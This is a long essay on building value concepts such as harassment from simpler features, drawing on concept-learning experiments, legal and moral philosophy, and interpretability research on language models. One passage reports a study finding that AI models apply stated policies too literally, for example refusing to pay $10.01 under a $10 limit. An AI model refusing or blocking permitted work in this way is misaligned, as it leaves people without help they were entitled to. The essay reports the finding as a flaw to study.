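Suppose a platform bans messages that are hostile and persistent, and its detector requires a score of at least 0.5 for each trait. Someone sends two vicious messages, which score 0.9 for hostility and 0.4 for persistence. The detector doesn't flag them. A moderator who averages the two scores gets 0.65 and bans the sender.

The case against the moderator is strongest when each condition protects someone. In the trial for receiving stolen goods that Hampton recalls, the jury had to be sure that the accused knew the goods were stolen. A juror who pools the evidence for all the conditions might let overwhelming evidence of possession make up for weak evidence of knowledge, and convict someone who bought a stolen bicycle in good faith.

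People's own standards also count against pooling. It sounds wrong to say that chess is "a sport which is also a game" but isn't a sport. *Thinking Intuitively* (Hampton, 2012) suggests that merged concepts explain the Linda problem too. In a related experiment, 46% of people thought "all lambs are friendly" was more likely to be true than "all dirty German lambs are friendly", although the first can't be true unless the second is. If pooling produces such clear errors, a developer has reason not to build it into a detector.

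However, the Linda problem has a correct answer regardless of what people think, while the meaning of "sport" depends largely on how people use the word. Hampton argues that theorists whose intuitions about meaning differ from ordinary speakers' should change their theory. Ordinary speakers' answers follow a regular pattern, and "sports which are games" may not mean the overlap of two categories. Pooling also makes moral sense in the moderator's case. The viciousness and number of messages both add to the harm, so more of one can reasonably make up for less of the other.

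Some apparent contradictions may come from using a word in two senses, rather than from a mistake or pooling. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, each with unclear boundaries. Someone who says that a cruel joke isn't harmful but later calls it "harmful and legal" may have been thinking of physical harm at first and emotional harm later. In that case, the developer needs separate features for the two kinds of harm.

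The disagreement matters only for some combinations. If both parts are clear-cut, as in "bachelor doctor", Hampton and Jönsson show that pooling the defining features gives the same answer as AND. They expect no conflict if only one part is vague, as in "bald bachelor". Most value concepts have several vague parts, so the choice of formula depends on where the "and" came from. If people agreed on a rule meant to require every condition, the formula should enforce it. Human labels may then be a poor guide, since *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that annotators tended to replace written rules with intuition, while language models followed the rules more closely. If the "and" is only an attempt to describe a judgement that people already make, a pooled threshold rule is probably closer to what they mean.

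Lowering the cut-offs to 0.4 would let the AND formula catch the two vicious messages, but it would also flag a message that scores 0.4 on both conditions, which the moderator would allow, so it can't replace pooling. To find such differences, a developer needs people's verdicts on whole cases as well as on the separate parts. When the verdicts conflict, it would help to show people their own answers and ask which one they want to change. Someone who withdraws "chess is a sport which is a game" was probably making a mistake. Someone who instead decides that chess is a sport has shown that the cut-off for "sport" was too strict.

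## Rules with exceptions in learning, law and morality

When people judge categories they already know, they often weigh features together instead of checking conditions one by one. Their judgments follow logical rules more closely when they learn a new category from examples, and experiments on this kind of learning are the best human evidence for concepts composed from simpler features. Law and ethics are harder cases because nobody supplies a complete list of the relevant features.

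### Six kinds of rule

In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins compared rules based on three yes-or-no features, such as shape, colour and size. Three features give eight possible objects. If four belong to the category and four don't, there are six types of category, ignoring which feature has which role.

Shepard and his colleagues tested only six people, so *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated the experiment with 120 students. Each student learned two of the six types, using squares and triangles that were large or small and had solid or dotted lines inside. A computer showed one shape at a time and gave feedback after each answer, until the student got 32 answers in a row right or reached 400 trials.

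| Type | What belongs to the category | Literals in the shortest formula | Average trials to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | 1 | 44 |
| II | (square AND solid) OR (triangle AND dotted) | 4 | 85 |
| III | (square AND large) OR (solid AND small) | 4 | 122 |
| IV | At least two of: square, solid, large | 5 | 127 |
| V | Squares, except that the small dotted square swaps places with the small dotted triangle | 6 | 134 |
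| VI | An odd number of: square, solid, large | 10 | over 190 |

A literal is one mention of a feature, with or without NOT ("triangle" counts as "NOT square"). The order of difficulty was the same as in 1961, and types III, IV and V did not differ significantly.

Type IV is a pure threshold rule, and its prototype is the large solid square. Type II is an XOR, which no weighted sum of single features can express. People took about 50% longer to learn type IV than type II, though type IV should have been easier if people naturally added up features.

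This doesn't prove that people store formulas. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues fitted four models to the learning curves, and the best fit came from ALCOVE, an exemplar model that learns how much attention to give each feature. It can ignore size in type II but needs all three features in types III to V. Nosofsky and Johansen add that exemplar models explain other results that had looked like evidence for rules.

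The advantage of type II also depends on people being able to attend to the features separately. When the features are hard to separate, people find type II harder than types III to V, as Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) note in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*. Rhesus monkeys also find type II harder than these types. Many features of conduct may be hard to separate. For instance, it is difficult to judge how insulting a remark is without considering whether it was a joke.

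### Difficulty and the length of the formula

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that the difficulty of learning a concept is proportional to its complexity, meaning the number of literals in its shortest equivalent formula. For example, (A AND B) OR (A AND NOT B) has four literals but is equivalent to A, so its complexity is 1.

Feldman tested 41 types of concept with three or four features and between two and four members. Participants saw drawings of amoebas, divided into examples and non-examples of a species, for 10 to 20 seconds. They then classified every possible amoeba from memory. They were less accurate on more complex concepts.

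They also did better when the smaller group was called the species. This could explain an older finding that AND is easier to learn than OR. "A AND B" and "A OR B" both have two literals and separate one combination of features from the other three, but that combination is the whole category for AND and the only one excluded for OR.

Complexity and this second effect together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. That is a lot for such a simple measure, but it leaves plenty unexplained. Feldman's lengths were also only approximate, because finding the shortest formula is computationally very hard in general. He gave types III and IV a length of 6 each. Goodman and colleagues give the four-literal formula for type III in the table, and five literals are enough for type IV:

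(square AND (solid OR large)) OR (solid AND large)

With these corrections the order of difficulty still fits, except that types II and III tie, although type III took students 36 more trials.

In the commentary *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond this restricted domain. If it extends to rules about conduct, a new moderator could probably learn the harassment formula quickly because it has only four literals, but each extra clause would make it harder to learn and apply.

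### A simple rule first, then its exceptions

RULEX, short for "rule plus exception", is a model of how people arrive at such rules. According to Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, people form simple logical rules and remember occasional exceptions to them. Navarro (2005), in *Analyzing the RULEX model of category learning*, sets out the steps:

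1. Try a rule that uses one feature, and drop it at the first mistake.
2. If every such rule fails, try them again with a lower standard. Keep a rule for a minimum number of trials, drop it if its accuracy falls too low, and adopt it permanently if it passes a stricter test later.
3. If that fails, try rules that use two features. Some learners do this before step 2.
4. Once a rule is in place, start storing the cases it gets wrong. If no rule was good enough, store cases without one.

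A learner doesn't store every exception. In Navarro's version, the probability of storing a new one is

σγᵐ

where m is the number of exceptions already in memory. If σ is 0.8 and γ is 0.7, the learner has an 80% chance of storing the first exception but only a 27% chance of storing the fourth.

The steps give roughly the right order for the six types. In type I, "square" classifies all eight objects correctly. In type II, a rule with one feature is right only half the time, but a rule with two features is always right. In types III to V, the best rules with one or two features are right for six of the eight objects, so the learner has to store exceptions. In type VI, no rule with one or two features does better than chance, so the learner has to memorise the objects.

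The learner checks a new case against the exceptions first and then the rule, as in a decision list. In the original version, an exception may record only some of a case's features. A moderator whose rule is "threats are harassment" might remember the boxers' case as "threat before a fight" or as "threat at a sports event". The second description would also excuse a fan who threatens the referee, at least until someone corrected the moderator.

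*Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning* (Palmeri and Nosofsky, 1993) compared a rule model, RULEX, with an exemplar model, ALCOVE, on data from 227 students. The students learned to sort nine drawings of rockets by planet, using categories that no simple rule fits perfectly. They then sorted seven new rockets without feedback. RULEX explained 99.1% of the variance in the average answers, and ALCOVE explained 98.6%.

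The models differed more at the level of individuals. There are 128 ways to sort seven rockets into two groups, and the more successful half of the students used only 31 of these patterns. Two of the three most common patterns matched a rule about a single feature, and RULEX predicted that these would be common. The third looked like the result of comparing the rockets with remembered ones, and only ALCOVE predicted that it would be common. RULEX explained 68% of the variance in how often the patterns occurred, and ALCOVE explained 50.9%.

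Some students also said afterwards that they had used simple rules, and others that they had just memorised the rockets. A formula fitted to moderators' average verdict may therefore describe the reasoning of only some of them.

### Weighing rules by probability

RULEX describes a search for rules. Goodman and colleagues asked which rule a learner ought to believe, given the examples. Their model gives each formula F a probability proportional to

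P(F) × exp(−bQ)

Here Q is the number of examples that F gets wrong, and b sets how heavily each error counts. The prior P(F) comes from a procedure that builds an OR of ANDs through a series of random choices, such as whether to add another condition. Longer formulas require more choices, so they start out less probable.

The rocket categories show the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. A rule about one feature gets seven of the nine training examples right. A formula with four literals gets all nine right, but its prior probability is tens of thousands of times lower. The simple rule's two errors divide its probability by exp(2b), which is about 7 when b is 1 and about 163,000 when b is 6. The simple rule is therefore more probable when b is 1, but the longer formula is more probable when b is 6. In this model, seeing the same examples N times has the same effect as multiplying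 b by N, so a learner should start with simple rules and move to more accurate ones with practice.

The model also explains typicality without prototypes. After a few examples, several strict rules remain plausible. A case that satisfies all of them seems a better member of the category than one that satisfies only some, even though each rule either includes or excludes a case.

On a later version of the rocket task, the model and RULEX each explained 98% of the variance in average answers. For individual patterns of answers, the model explained 85% and RULEX 86%. The model had one adjustable parameter, while RULEX had at least four.

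Most such experiments use three or four features and show people at least half of all possible objects. Goodman and colleagues therefore tested 47 students on amoebas with seven features, which gave 128 possible amoebas. The students studied three to six examples of a species and two non-examples for up to half a minute, then classified all 128. Most seemed to use rules with only one or two features. One student's answers matched a rule about a single feature 97% of the time, although a rule about a different feature would have fitted the training examples perfectly. Two moderators could likewise learn different rules for harassment from the same few cases and not notice until they disagreed about a new one.

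### What can follow "unless"

In all these experiments the researchers chose the features, and the set of possible cases was finite and known. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought legal concepts were different. In *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights* (1949), he described a student who has learned the conditions for a valid contract, such as offer and acceptance. The student still has to learn what can follow "unless", because fraud, duress or insanity can defeat a contract that meets every condition. Hart called concepts like this defeasible.

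Hart objected to replacing the list of defences with a single condition, such as "both parties freely agreed", because words like "freely" get their content from the defences they rule out. If he is right, adding the feature "freely agreed" to a formula just moves the list of exceptions into the feature, where a reviewer can't see it.

Hart later argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. Someone who has promised to visit a friend may stay away to look after a person who is dangerously ill, and countless other emergencies would also excuse them. He thought such promises still bind: "A rule that ends with the word 'unless…' is still a rule." People can follow such a rule because they can recognise a good excuse when one comes up. A formula that runs automatically can't do this, so its author must either stop the list of exceptions somewhere or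 send unfamiliar cases to a person.

### The wording of a rule and its purpose

Hart's best-known example, from 1958, is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Bicycles and roller skates are debatable, but he thought the wording alone settled the case of an ordinary car. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that even clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. Suppose residents want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but if the rule exists to keep visitors safe, it seems odd to say that the memorial breaks it.

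Later experiments tested how the public judges cases like these. In a survey about a restaurant that bans dogs because they bother customers, 97% of volunteers said that a badly behaved dog broke the rule, 48% said that a guide dog did, and 7% said that a goldfish did. For other rules, such as those about shoes in the house and phones in class, people saw a violation in 62% of cases that broke only the rule's wording and in 22% of cases that defeated only its purpose.

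This seems to favour Hart, but the result depended on what else the researchers asked. Volunteers who also judged whether the person was morally to blame treated breaches of the rule's wording as worse violations than breaches of its purpose. Volunteers who didn't judge blame treated the two about equally. Perhaps people who have already expressed their moral view take the question about the rule to be about its wording. A developer who collects labels for "breaks the rule" and "is blameworthy" on the same screen may therefore get more literal answers about the rule than one who asks only about the rule.

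In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022) found that people in 15 countries generally favored a rule's wording over its purpose, though the strength of this preference varied a great deal. Legal experts were more inclined than other people to ignore their moral view of the act they were judging. In a game, an incentive to match another player's answers without communicating made people interpret rules more literally. The researchers suggest that wording gives people with different moral views something to agree on.

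Even so, when someone breaks the wording of a rule but has done nothing blameworthy, only about half of participants say that the person broke the rule, according to da Franca Couto Fernandes de Almeida, Struchiner and Hannikainen (2023), in *Rule is a dual character concept*. A formula can represent either reading, as long as the model has a feature for the wording and another for the purpose:

vehicle in the park

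vehicle in the park AND endangers visitors

The second formula allows the memorial without mentioning memorials. A clause about purpose can cover exceptions that nobody has thought of, but it needs a feature that recognises danger in unfamiliar situations, while the first formula needs only a feature for vehicles in the park.

### Reasons that change sides

Moral philosophers disagree about whether exceptions follow any general pattern. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs and not harming others. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each one counts but another can outweigh it. Someone who breaks an appointment to help the victims of an accident acts rightly, but the promise still counts in favour of keeping the appointment. Ross gave no general ranking of the duties and left the weighing to judgement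 in each case.

On this view, a promise can vary in weight, but it never counts against the promised act. In a threshold rule with fixed weights, each feature also always counts in the same direction. The same is true of the harassment formula, where a threat can only make a message more likely to count as harassment and a teaching context can only make it less likely.

Jonathan Dancy denies that moral reasons work this way. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he says that having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender. But if the lender stole it from a library, Dancy thinks the borrower has no reason at all to return it to the lender, rather than a reason that the library's claim outweighs. A reason can even reverse. The pleasure an act gives usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse.

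Reversals are easy to find in harassment. An apology usually makes a message less objectionable, but the fiftieth apology to someone who has asked for no further contact is part of the harassment. No single fixed weight for "apology" can represent this. A weighted sum can represent it if it includes a conjunction as an extra term. The apology's contribution to the harassment score could be

−1(apology) + 2(apology AND asked for no contact)

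This value is −1 in ordinary cases and +1 after someone has asked not to be contacted. The reversal is therefore evidence against simple weighted lists of features, but not against logical formulas in general.

### Whether the exceptions ever end

Dancy draws a stronger conclusion, that morality doesn't depend on general principles. Applied to formulas, his argument would be that for any formula, there is a possible case in which some further feature changes the verdict. If so, every exception may have exceptions, and no finite formula is correct.

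The conclusion follows from the premise, but examples of reversal don't establish the premise. If only n features ever matter, and each exception to an exception introduces at least one new feature, the chain must stop after at most n steps. If a fixed set of yes-or-no features settles every case, a formula exists however often the features reverse each other. The argument therefore works only if the supply of morally relevant features is unlimited.

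If the features are concrete, it is quite plausible that no formula could cover every exception. There are endless ways to force someone to agree to something, such as threatening their dog or hiding their passport, but a single feature for coercion could cover all of them. The exceptions would defeat every formula only if they had nothing in common that a limited number of features could capture. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make the related point in *What Does Holism Have to Do with Moral Particularism?* (2005) that a principle can itself state the conditions under which something counts as a reason.

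In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that people learn words such as "right" from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones, so the cases must share some pattern. A defender of Dancy can answer that the pattern may be a resemblance that nobody can put into words. That is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it accepts that a finite brain can follow the pattern. A formula that imitated the pattern might run to millions of clauses and be of little use to a reviewer.

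Dancy's examples show that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, and that a list of exceptions may be very long, but they don't rule out a finite formula. For a composed concept, the length of the formula matters more than whether one exists. If whether an apology helps could depend on any combination of ten other features, each present or absent, there would be 1,024 situations to check, but a short formula is enough if it depends on only one or two of them. People's verdicts on actual cases can show which possibility is closer to the truth.

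### When people allow an exception

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, collected such verdicts for the rule against jumping a queue. They described people who had various reasons for wanting to go to the front, in places such as a delicatessen or an airport, and asked whether doing so was acceptable. They also asked about features of each case, such as how long the others would have to wait and what would happen if everybody did the same. They then built a model in which people can either apply the rule directly or work out the consequences of breaking it.

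Those features are general enough to apply to queues that nobody in the study considered. This is some evidence that many exceptions come from a few shared considerations, at least for a minor rule whose purpose everyone understands. The same may not be true of fairness or consent.

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) had language models predict people's verdicts on 148 cases involving queue-jumping, damage to property and a ban on jumping noisily into a swimming pool. The predictions improved when a model was made to consider the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before answering. This method beat the best existing model they tested by 6.2 F1 points. Those models are now far out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

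Later, *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) found that even models good at reasoning followed a stated policy too strictly, in cases where most people would bend it. For example, a model with a limit of $10 for a bag of flour might refuse to pay $10.01. Training on people's explanations for their decisions brought the models closer to human judgement. A model that applies rules literally is a poor source of examples for finding missing exceptions.

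### A default that a network overrides

Researchers have found at least one rule with an exception inside a language model. In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer a question about a person. They replaced parts of the model with an approximation that is easier to interpret, then traced which features strengthened or weakened one another.

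A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. When the model recognises a name, features for known entities suppress this default. The model therefore answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. As a formula, the circuit is roughly

can't answer = question to the assistant AND NOT familiar name

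The researchers checked this by changing the activations. When they suppressed the features for a known answer, the model declined to answer about Jordan. When they activated those features for Batkin, it made up a sport. This showed that the exception affects what the model does. People could find and name features for both parts of this rule, unlike in absorption, where a feature's misleading label omits the exception.

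The evidence comes from an older model and a few prompts, and the researchers said their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The circuit is also graded, with stronger recognition causing stronger suppression, so the formula simplifies it.

The exception also depends on the wrong condition. "Can't answer" should be cancelled only when the model has the answer, but a familiar name can be enough. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he didn't write. Apparently, his familiar name suppressed the default and the model guessed.

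## Concepts as parts of theories

In the last example, a familiar name was the wrong condition for answering a question. People can see this because they know what the exception is for. According to the theory view, people use explanatory beliefs like this one to decide which features matter for a concept. A list of features leaves these beliefs out, whether it joins the features with AND and OR or gives them weights.

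### What makes a feature relevant

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made the best-known case for this view in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985). They argued that similarity can't fully explain what holds a category together, because any two things are similar in countless ways. For example, plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 10,000 kg, less than 10,001 kg, and so on. Similarity is meaningful only after someone has decided which features count.

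Amos Tversky's formula for similarity, which Murphy and Medin discuss, has the same gap:

similarity(A, B) = θf(shared features) − αf(features of A only) − βf(features of B only)

Here f measures how important each group of features is, and θ, α and β set how much each group counts. These values change with the context and the task, so the explanation depends largely on what determines them.

An SAE reduces the endless list of features to a finite one. But its units help reconstruct the activations of a network trained to predict text, so they aren't necessarily relevant to harassment. A probe's weights may likewise fail on cases unlike its training examples.

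Murphy and Medin describe a man who jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on. People may conclude that he is drunk, although few would list "jumps into pools fully clothed" as a feature of drunkenness. His behaviour fits their beliefs about how alcohol affects judgement. If a child were drowning in the pool, people would explain the same jump differently.

Something similar can happen with harassment. Suppose a woman moves house to get away from her former husband, and he texts her, "I like the new curtains." The message is frightening because it shows that he has found the house, even though it contains no threat or insult and a compliment usually makes a message less objectionable. Someone who understands this can write a new clause, such as "reveals knowledge of the recipient's home AND the recipient was hiding it", but they need the explanation before they know which clause to write.

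A later critic of the theory view argued that Murphy and Medin had conflated several questions, such as what makes a concept useful and what determines what it refers to, and that comparing concepts to theories doesn't answer them. Another problem is that people tend to overestimate how well they understand the causes of everyday things, so their "theories" may lack detail. Medin later took a milder position. *Respects for Similarity*, which he co-wrote, argues that psychologists may know enough about which respects people use in comparisons to keep similarity as a useful explanation.

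### A raccoon that looks like a skunk

Frank Keil (1989) tested whether children classify animals by more than their appearance. In one story, retold in JoVE's *Categories and inductive inferences*, a raccoon ends up black with a white stripe and has implanted glands that make it smell like a skunk. Keil asked children whether the animal was now a raccoon or a skunk. He also told them about artefacts, such as a tyre made into a shoe.

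The younger children often thought the animal had become a skunk, while older children usually said it was still a raccoon. Children of all ages thought the artefacts had changed. The older children therefore seemed to treat appearance as good evidence of what kind of animal something is, but not as what makes it that kind of animal.

Asplin (1998) repeated the experiment in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults. On the scale below, 1 means the animal or plant has changed kind and 3 means it hasn't. The figures for Keil's study are estimates from his graphs, and Asplin's figures are for familiar animals and plants.

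| Age | Keil's interviews | Scripted interviews: what is it now? | Scripted interviews: what offspring will it have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 5 and 6 | 1.75 | – | – |
| About 7 | 2.5 | 1.02 | 1.48 |
| About 10 | 2.8 | 1.35 | 1.73 |
| Adults | – | 1.78 | 2.27 |

The difference between age groups reappeared, but the scores were much lower. Keil's interviewers knew what he expected to find. They challenged the children's answers and often told them what kind of babies the animal would have. Asplin's interviewer didn't know the hypotheses and followed a script. The challenges from Keil's interviewers may have made children think harder or led them to the expected answer.

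At least eight of Asplin's participants consistently said that an animal or plant had changed but would have offspring of its original kind. A single yes-or-no feature for "raccoon" would not capture this distinction.

Asplin also used living things that the participants probably didn't know, such as the hoatzin, a bird that climbs trees with its wings. They treated these much as they treated familiar ones. They had no memories of hoatzins to draw on, so they probably relied on a general belief about living things.

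### Between a coin and a pizza

Lance Rips (1989) looked for cases in which people judge an object to be more similar to one category but classify it in another. He asked people to imagine a round object three inches across, halfway between their estimates of the size of a quarter (the American 25-cent coin) and of the smallest pizza. Of the people asked to classify it, 63% chose pizza, but 69% of those asked to judge similarity said it was more like a quarter. People know that pizzas vary in size and that a mint makes every quarter the same size.

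Other researchers failed to reproduce this result in 1994. They then asked people to think aloud, as Rips had done, and found a smaller difference. Of those who classified the object, 67% said it was a pizza, while those who judged similarity were evenly divided. When the description added that the object was silver-coloured, 77% classified it as a quarter.

Even the original result isn't a problem for every list of features. A rule that measures distance in standard deviations can reproduce it:

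z = |size − category average| / standard deviation

Suppose pizzas average 12 inches across with a standard deviation of 3, and quarters average 1 inch with a standard deviation of 0.01. A three-inch object is 9 inches from the average pizza and only 2 from the average quarter, but it is 3 standard deviations from the pizza and 200 from the quarter. A difference-of-means probe ignores how much sizes vary within each category, while a formula can require a quarter to be close to one inch across.

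In another experiment, students learned two categories of artificial shapes. They classified new shapes by an inconspicuous feature that every member of a category had, but judged similarity by a more noticeable feature that only some members had. Since the shapes had no hidden causes to reason about, this shows that people can classify things differently from how they judge similarity by following a rule, without a theory. A theory helps when circumstances change. If the mint announced a three-inch commemorative quarter, people could immediately accept it as a quarter, but a rule fitted to old coins would exclude it.

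Rips also described a birdlike creature that comes to look like an insect after exposure to toxic waste, but still has birdlike offspring. On average, people thought it was more typical of an insect but more likely to be a bird. Later researchers repeated this experiment with 32 students, who rated such animals from 1 (the original kind) to 10 (the new kind). The average was 8.5 for typicality and 4.8 for membership. The membership average combined two opposing views, since 12 students consistently thought the animals had changed kind and the other 20 thought they hadn't.

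The result also depended on how the researchers asked. When one group judged typicality and another judged membership, most people classified the animals by their new appearance and behaviour. In a third experiment, students chose the new kind about 84% of the time, and about 95% of the time when the story left out the offspring. Many of the people who chose the new kind may still have been thinking about causes, since an animal that behaves like an insect has presumably changed inside too.

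This suggests a compromise, in which people compare features but give more weight to those that cause others. Steven Sloman, Bradley Love and Woo-kyoung Ahn (1998) proposed a way to calculate how central each feature is:

new cᵢ = Σ dᵢⱼ cⱼ

Here cⱼ is the current centrality of feature j, and dᵢⱼ is how strongly feature j depends on feature i. The calculation repeats until the relative values settle. Suppose a wish to frighten someone leads to threats with strength 0.9, to repeated messages with strength 0.6 and to visits with strength 0.5. If every feature starts at 1, the wish has a centrality of 2.0 after one round. A developer could use these values as weights in a threshold rule, but a hidden motive is much harder to detect in text than a threat.

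### Whether the harm was intentional

Someone who builds a value concept from features might use "intentional" as one of its neutral parts. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, found that people's use of this word depends on their values. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman who approves a programme to make money. The chairman knows it will also harm the environment and says he doesn't care. In another version, the programme will help the environment instead.

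When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but only 23% said he had helped it intentionally when it benefited. A second experiment with 42 people involved a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. 77% said he had intentionally put them in the line of fire when his order did so, compared with 30% who said he had intentionally taken them out of it when his order did that.

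Across both experiments, people gave the men an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but 1.4 for praise. Knobe suggested that this difference might explain why the answers about intention differed. Other researchers think that any broken norm can have this effect, or that people interpret "intentionally" in different ways.

FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two successful ones. In one of them, the two versions differed by 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original study. However, an Iranian study with more varied stories, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the replicability of the Knobe effect"), did not find the effect.

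The majority's answers fit a short formula:

intentional = aimed at it OR (foresaw it AND it was bad)

So the Knobe effect doesn't show that formulas can't represent intention. But it could mislead someone who uses "intentional" as a part. Suppose a developer writes "harm AND intentional", hoping to exclude harm that people foresaw but didn't want. Since harm is bad, this becomes

harm AND (aimed at it OR foresaw it)

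The rule now includes the cases the developer wanted to exclude. Using "aimed at it" directly would avoid this. Switching to "knew it would happen" may not help, because researchers have found that people are also more willing to say the chairman knew he would harm the environment than that he knew he would help it.

### Two tests for being a scientist

In *Dual Character Concepts and the Normative Dimension of Conceptual Representation* (2013), Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman found that some concepts, including "scientist" and "artist", have both a descriptive test and an evaluative one. Someone who runs experiments and publishes the results is a scientist in the descriptive sense. If she ignores evidence against her opinions, people may say that she isn't a true scientist. Someone without a laboratory who cares deeply about evidence might be a scientist only in the evaluative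 sense.

The researchers describe these concepts as combining concrete features with the abstract values they serve. Serving those values is different from being good at something. For example, a person can be a bad second cousin, but it would be strange to say he isn't a true second cousin because he never calls.

Joining the two tests in a single formula would lose information, because AND would exclude the careless researcher entirely and OR would count her as a scientist without qualification. The developer needs two formulas and has to decide which one a policy is about. The same problem could arise with "honest". A politician who never states a falsehood but constantly misleads people passes one test for honesty, though many people would deny that he is truly honest.

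The second test also has to connect the concrete features to the value. Running experiments matters to being a scientist because it helps people find out what is true. A list that includes "runs experiments" and "cares about truth" leaves out this connection, so someone who cares about truth but runs experiments only to please an employer would satisfy the list.

### Whether cruel acts share a pattern

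Words such as "cruel" and "kind" describe conduct and also judge it. Some philosophers think these two functions can be separated. On their account, a neutral description determines which acts are cruel, and calling them "cruel" adds disapproval. If they are right, an outsider who felt no disapproval could learn the description and use the word correctly in new cases.

John McDowell rejected this in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). He argued that the things a value word applies to may have nothing in common that someone could recognise without understanding the outlook behind the word. For example, it can be kind to sit with a grieving friend or to leave him alone, to praise a nervous host's burnt dinner or to warn a singer that she has little chance of a career. These acts would look like an arbitrary collection if we described them only as movements, words and sounds.

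McDowell accepted that two acts can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. This guarantees at most a formula that lists every combination of neutral features separately, which isn't enough to give an outsider a usable pattern.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith replied to Dancy that reliable use of a word requires some pattern. The same reply applies to McDowell. A person who recognises cruelty receives only sights, sounds and words, which her brain turns into a verdict, so some rule must connect these neutral inputs to her verdicts.

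McDowell's defenders can accept this reply, which shows that reliable judgement has an ordinary explanation. The rule may depend on the person's ability to imagine how the victim feels and to care about it. If so, an outsider without that ability who had learned half of a very long rule couldn't guess the rest. McDowell's argument is therefore a serious objection to building "cruel" from a few neutral features, but not to the idea that a finite network could detect cruelty.

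Researchers could test how serious the objection is by training two detectors of cruelty, one on neutral features, such as pain and physical force, and the other on evaluative features as well. They would train both on cases of violence and neglect, then test them on cases of humiliation. If the neutral detector did equally well, that would count against McDowell, at least for cruelty. The main difficulty would be finding features that really are neutral, since Knobe's results show that even "intentional" may not be.

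### Starting from evaluative features

Language models learn from huge numbers of texts in which people call things cruel, kind or unfair, so a formula need not start from neutral features. The probe for ethics that Lampinen and colleagues trained on Gemma 3 suggests that models represent at least some evaluative properties. A developer with a good feature for "cruel" could define workplace bullying as

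cruel AND directed at an employee AND sent by a manager

This formula only limits an evaluative concept to certain people and situations, which ordinary logic does well. It doesn't define cruelty, so McDowell's argument doesn't apply to it. If the model has a good feature for harassment, the formula can be shortened to "harassment AND NOT quoted for teaching".

The disadvantage of using a single "cruel" feature is that a reviewer can see that it was active but not why. It might be responding to suffering or only to swearing. A formula built from "threat" and "demeaning remark" is easier to check, even if it misses more cases. The developer could use both and have a person review any message that activates "cruel" but none of the more specific features.

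Evaluative features may also reproduce the moral mistakes in a model's training data. Suppose a network learned only from old school manuals that recommended caning. It could predict perfectly when the manuals' writers would use the word "cruel" and still have no feature for cruelty that applies to caning. A person who shares the concern behind the word can argue that the writers were wrong about caning. Once someone has noticed the mistake, the developer could add "OR hits a child" to the formula, but editing the rest of the formula won't correct the feature itself.

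Such features can also be unstable, as the ethics probe was on opposite day. An evaluative part is most useful when people agree about it more than about the whole concept, and when its meaning stays the same in the conversations that matter.

### What the theory view predicts for networks

If the theory view is right, the relations between features should matter as well as their presence. A surgeon may hurt a patient in order to heal him, while a prison doctor may heal a prisoner so that the guards can go on hurting him. Both cases contain pain, healing, a doctor and a plan, but only the second is cruel. To distinguish them, a formula needs a feature or a relation for "in order to". Composed detectors have had weak results on relational tasks, which suggests that this won't be easy to find.

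A feature should also count differently in different explanations. Asplin describes an example from Medin and Edward Shoben (1988). Bananas and boomerangs are both curved, but the curve matters more to a boomerang, which needs it to work. People still regard a straightened banana as a banana, but they see a straightened boomerang as a stick.

Researchers could look for the same effect in a model's "harassment" score by writing pairs of messages that differ only in one feature:

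effect of feature a = score with a − score without a

In a weighted sum of single features, each feature has the same effect on the score in every context. On the theory view, a compliment about the curtains should lower the score when a neighbour sends it and raise it when the former husband does. But one such reversal would not be enough to support the theory view, since a conjunction can also represent it, as with Dancy's examples.

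A better test would change one fact and look at several features together. Suppose the model learns that the woman has asked her former husband never to contact her again. Compliments, apologies and gifts should all begin to count towards harassment, even if the training examples never paired them with such a request. A formula would need three new conjunctions to treat these separately, but only one if it used a feature for "unwanted contact". A good explanation can thus shorten a formula by identifying the feature that several exceptions share.

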